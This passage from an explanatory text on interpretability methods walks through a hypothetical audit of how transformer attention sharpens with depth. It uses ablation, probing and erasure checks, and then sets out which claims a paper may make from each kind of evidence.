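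When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of words, random scores had the lowest average in both models they tested. But on the companion metric, which removes the important words, the last layer's attention did no better than random in one model (0.768 against 0.779) and only slightly better in the other (0.507 against 0.499). Such a test should compare sharp and diffuse attention maps only after equalising the share of words kept, because sharpness changes how much of the text remains.

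### A second audit

In another hypothetical model, the sink share is 0.05 in both layers, but content entropy falls from 4.0 to 1.0 nats. Total entropy falls from 4.00 to 1.15, nearly the same drop as in the first audit, but this time the heads have become more selective. The passages stop before a verb, as in "The keys to the old cabinet", and layer 10 gives about two-thirds of its attention to "keys". The proposed explanation is that layer 3 identifies nouns, layer 8 uses them to find the subject, and layer 10 attends to the subject to choose "are" over "is". All the results below are invented.

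| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Value size | "Keys" supplies 70 percent of the weighted contributions | The attended token isn't empty |
| Random weights of the trained scale | Content entropy of 5.2 in layer 2 and 5.1 in layer 10 | Training produced the fall |
| Five training runs | Falls of 2.6 to 3.2 nats | The pattern is repeatable |
| Shuffled words | Layer 10 rises from 1.0 to 3.1 nats | Position alone doesn't explain the focus |
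| Links to "keys" cut in layers 8 to 12 | Probability of "are" drops from 0.92 to 0.48, or to 0.88 for control links | The model relies on these links |
| Value of "keys" set to zero in the same layers | The probability drops to 0.55 | Redistributed attention isn't the main cause |
| Probes with control tasks | Nouns are most readable in layer 3, subjects in layer 8 | The levels appear in order |
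| Noun label erased in layers 3 to 7 | Subject probe drops from 91 to 88 percent, or to 89 for random directions | No sign that the subject depends on the noun label |
| Subject label erased in layers 8 and 9 | Attention to "keys" drops from 0.66 to 0.20, or to 0.64 for random directions | The focus depends on the subject label |

The last two results support only part of the explanation. Layer 10 uses something that earlier layers found, so the sharp attention is part of a multi-step computation. But the model seems to find the subject without the noun label, perhaps from word order, so the proposed step from nouns to subjects has no support. The results would have supported that step too if erasing the noun label had reduced the subject probe's accuracy to near chance while erasing random directions had not lowered it. Retraining the model with an output gate could still show whether the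 narrowing depends on the design.

### What each result allows a paper to claim

| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Total entropy falls | "Attention weights become more concentrated" |
| Content entropy falls in individual heads | "Attention narrows" |
| The fall is absent with random weights and repeats across training runs | "The model learns to narrow its attention with depth" |
| Cutting the sharp links does more harm than cutting controls | "The model relies on this attention in this task" |
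| Selective probes find abstract properties later, at equal distances | "More abstract properties become readable in later layers" |
| Erasing the simpler property stops the abstract one from forming | "Later layers compose this abstraction from a simpler one" |
| Erasing an abstraction also broadens or redirects later attention | "The sharp attention depends on this abstraction" |

The first audit supports only the wording in the first row. The second supports the last row and everything up to the probes, but not the claim that subjects are composed from nouns.

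Each wording applies only to the properties, layers and inputs that the researchers tested. To claim that layers compose abstractions throughout a model, they would need successful removals for many pairs of properties, including pairs in the model's second half, where Csordás and colleagues found little dependence between layers.
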